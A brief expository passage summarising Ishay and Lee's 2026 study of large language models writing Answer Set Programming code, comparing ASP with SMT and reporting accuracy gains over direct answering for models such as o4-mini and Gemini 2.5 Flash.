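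Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, studied this with newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, that could revise their programs after seeing the solver's output. They report that, in a preliminary comparison, ASP did significantly better than SMT, the kind of formal language Z3 uses, on problems with default rules and exceptions. On one set of such problems, the five models averaged 59.0% when answering directly and 90.5% when writing ASP programs.

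Ishay and Lee also found that a model's skill at reasoning doesn't predict its skill at translation. Across all their tests, o4-mini averaged 63.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.3% when they answered directly. When they wrote ASP programs instead, o4-mini reached 82.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.9%.
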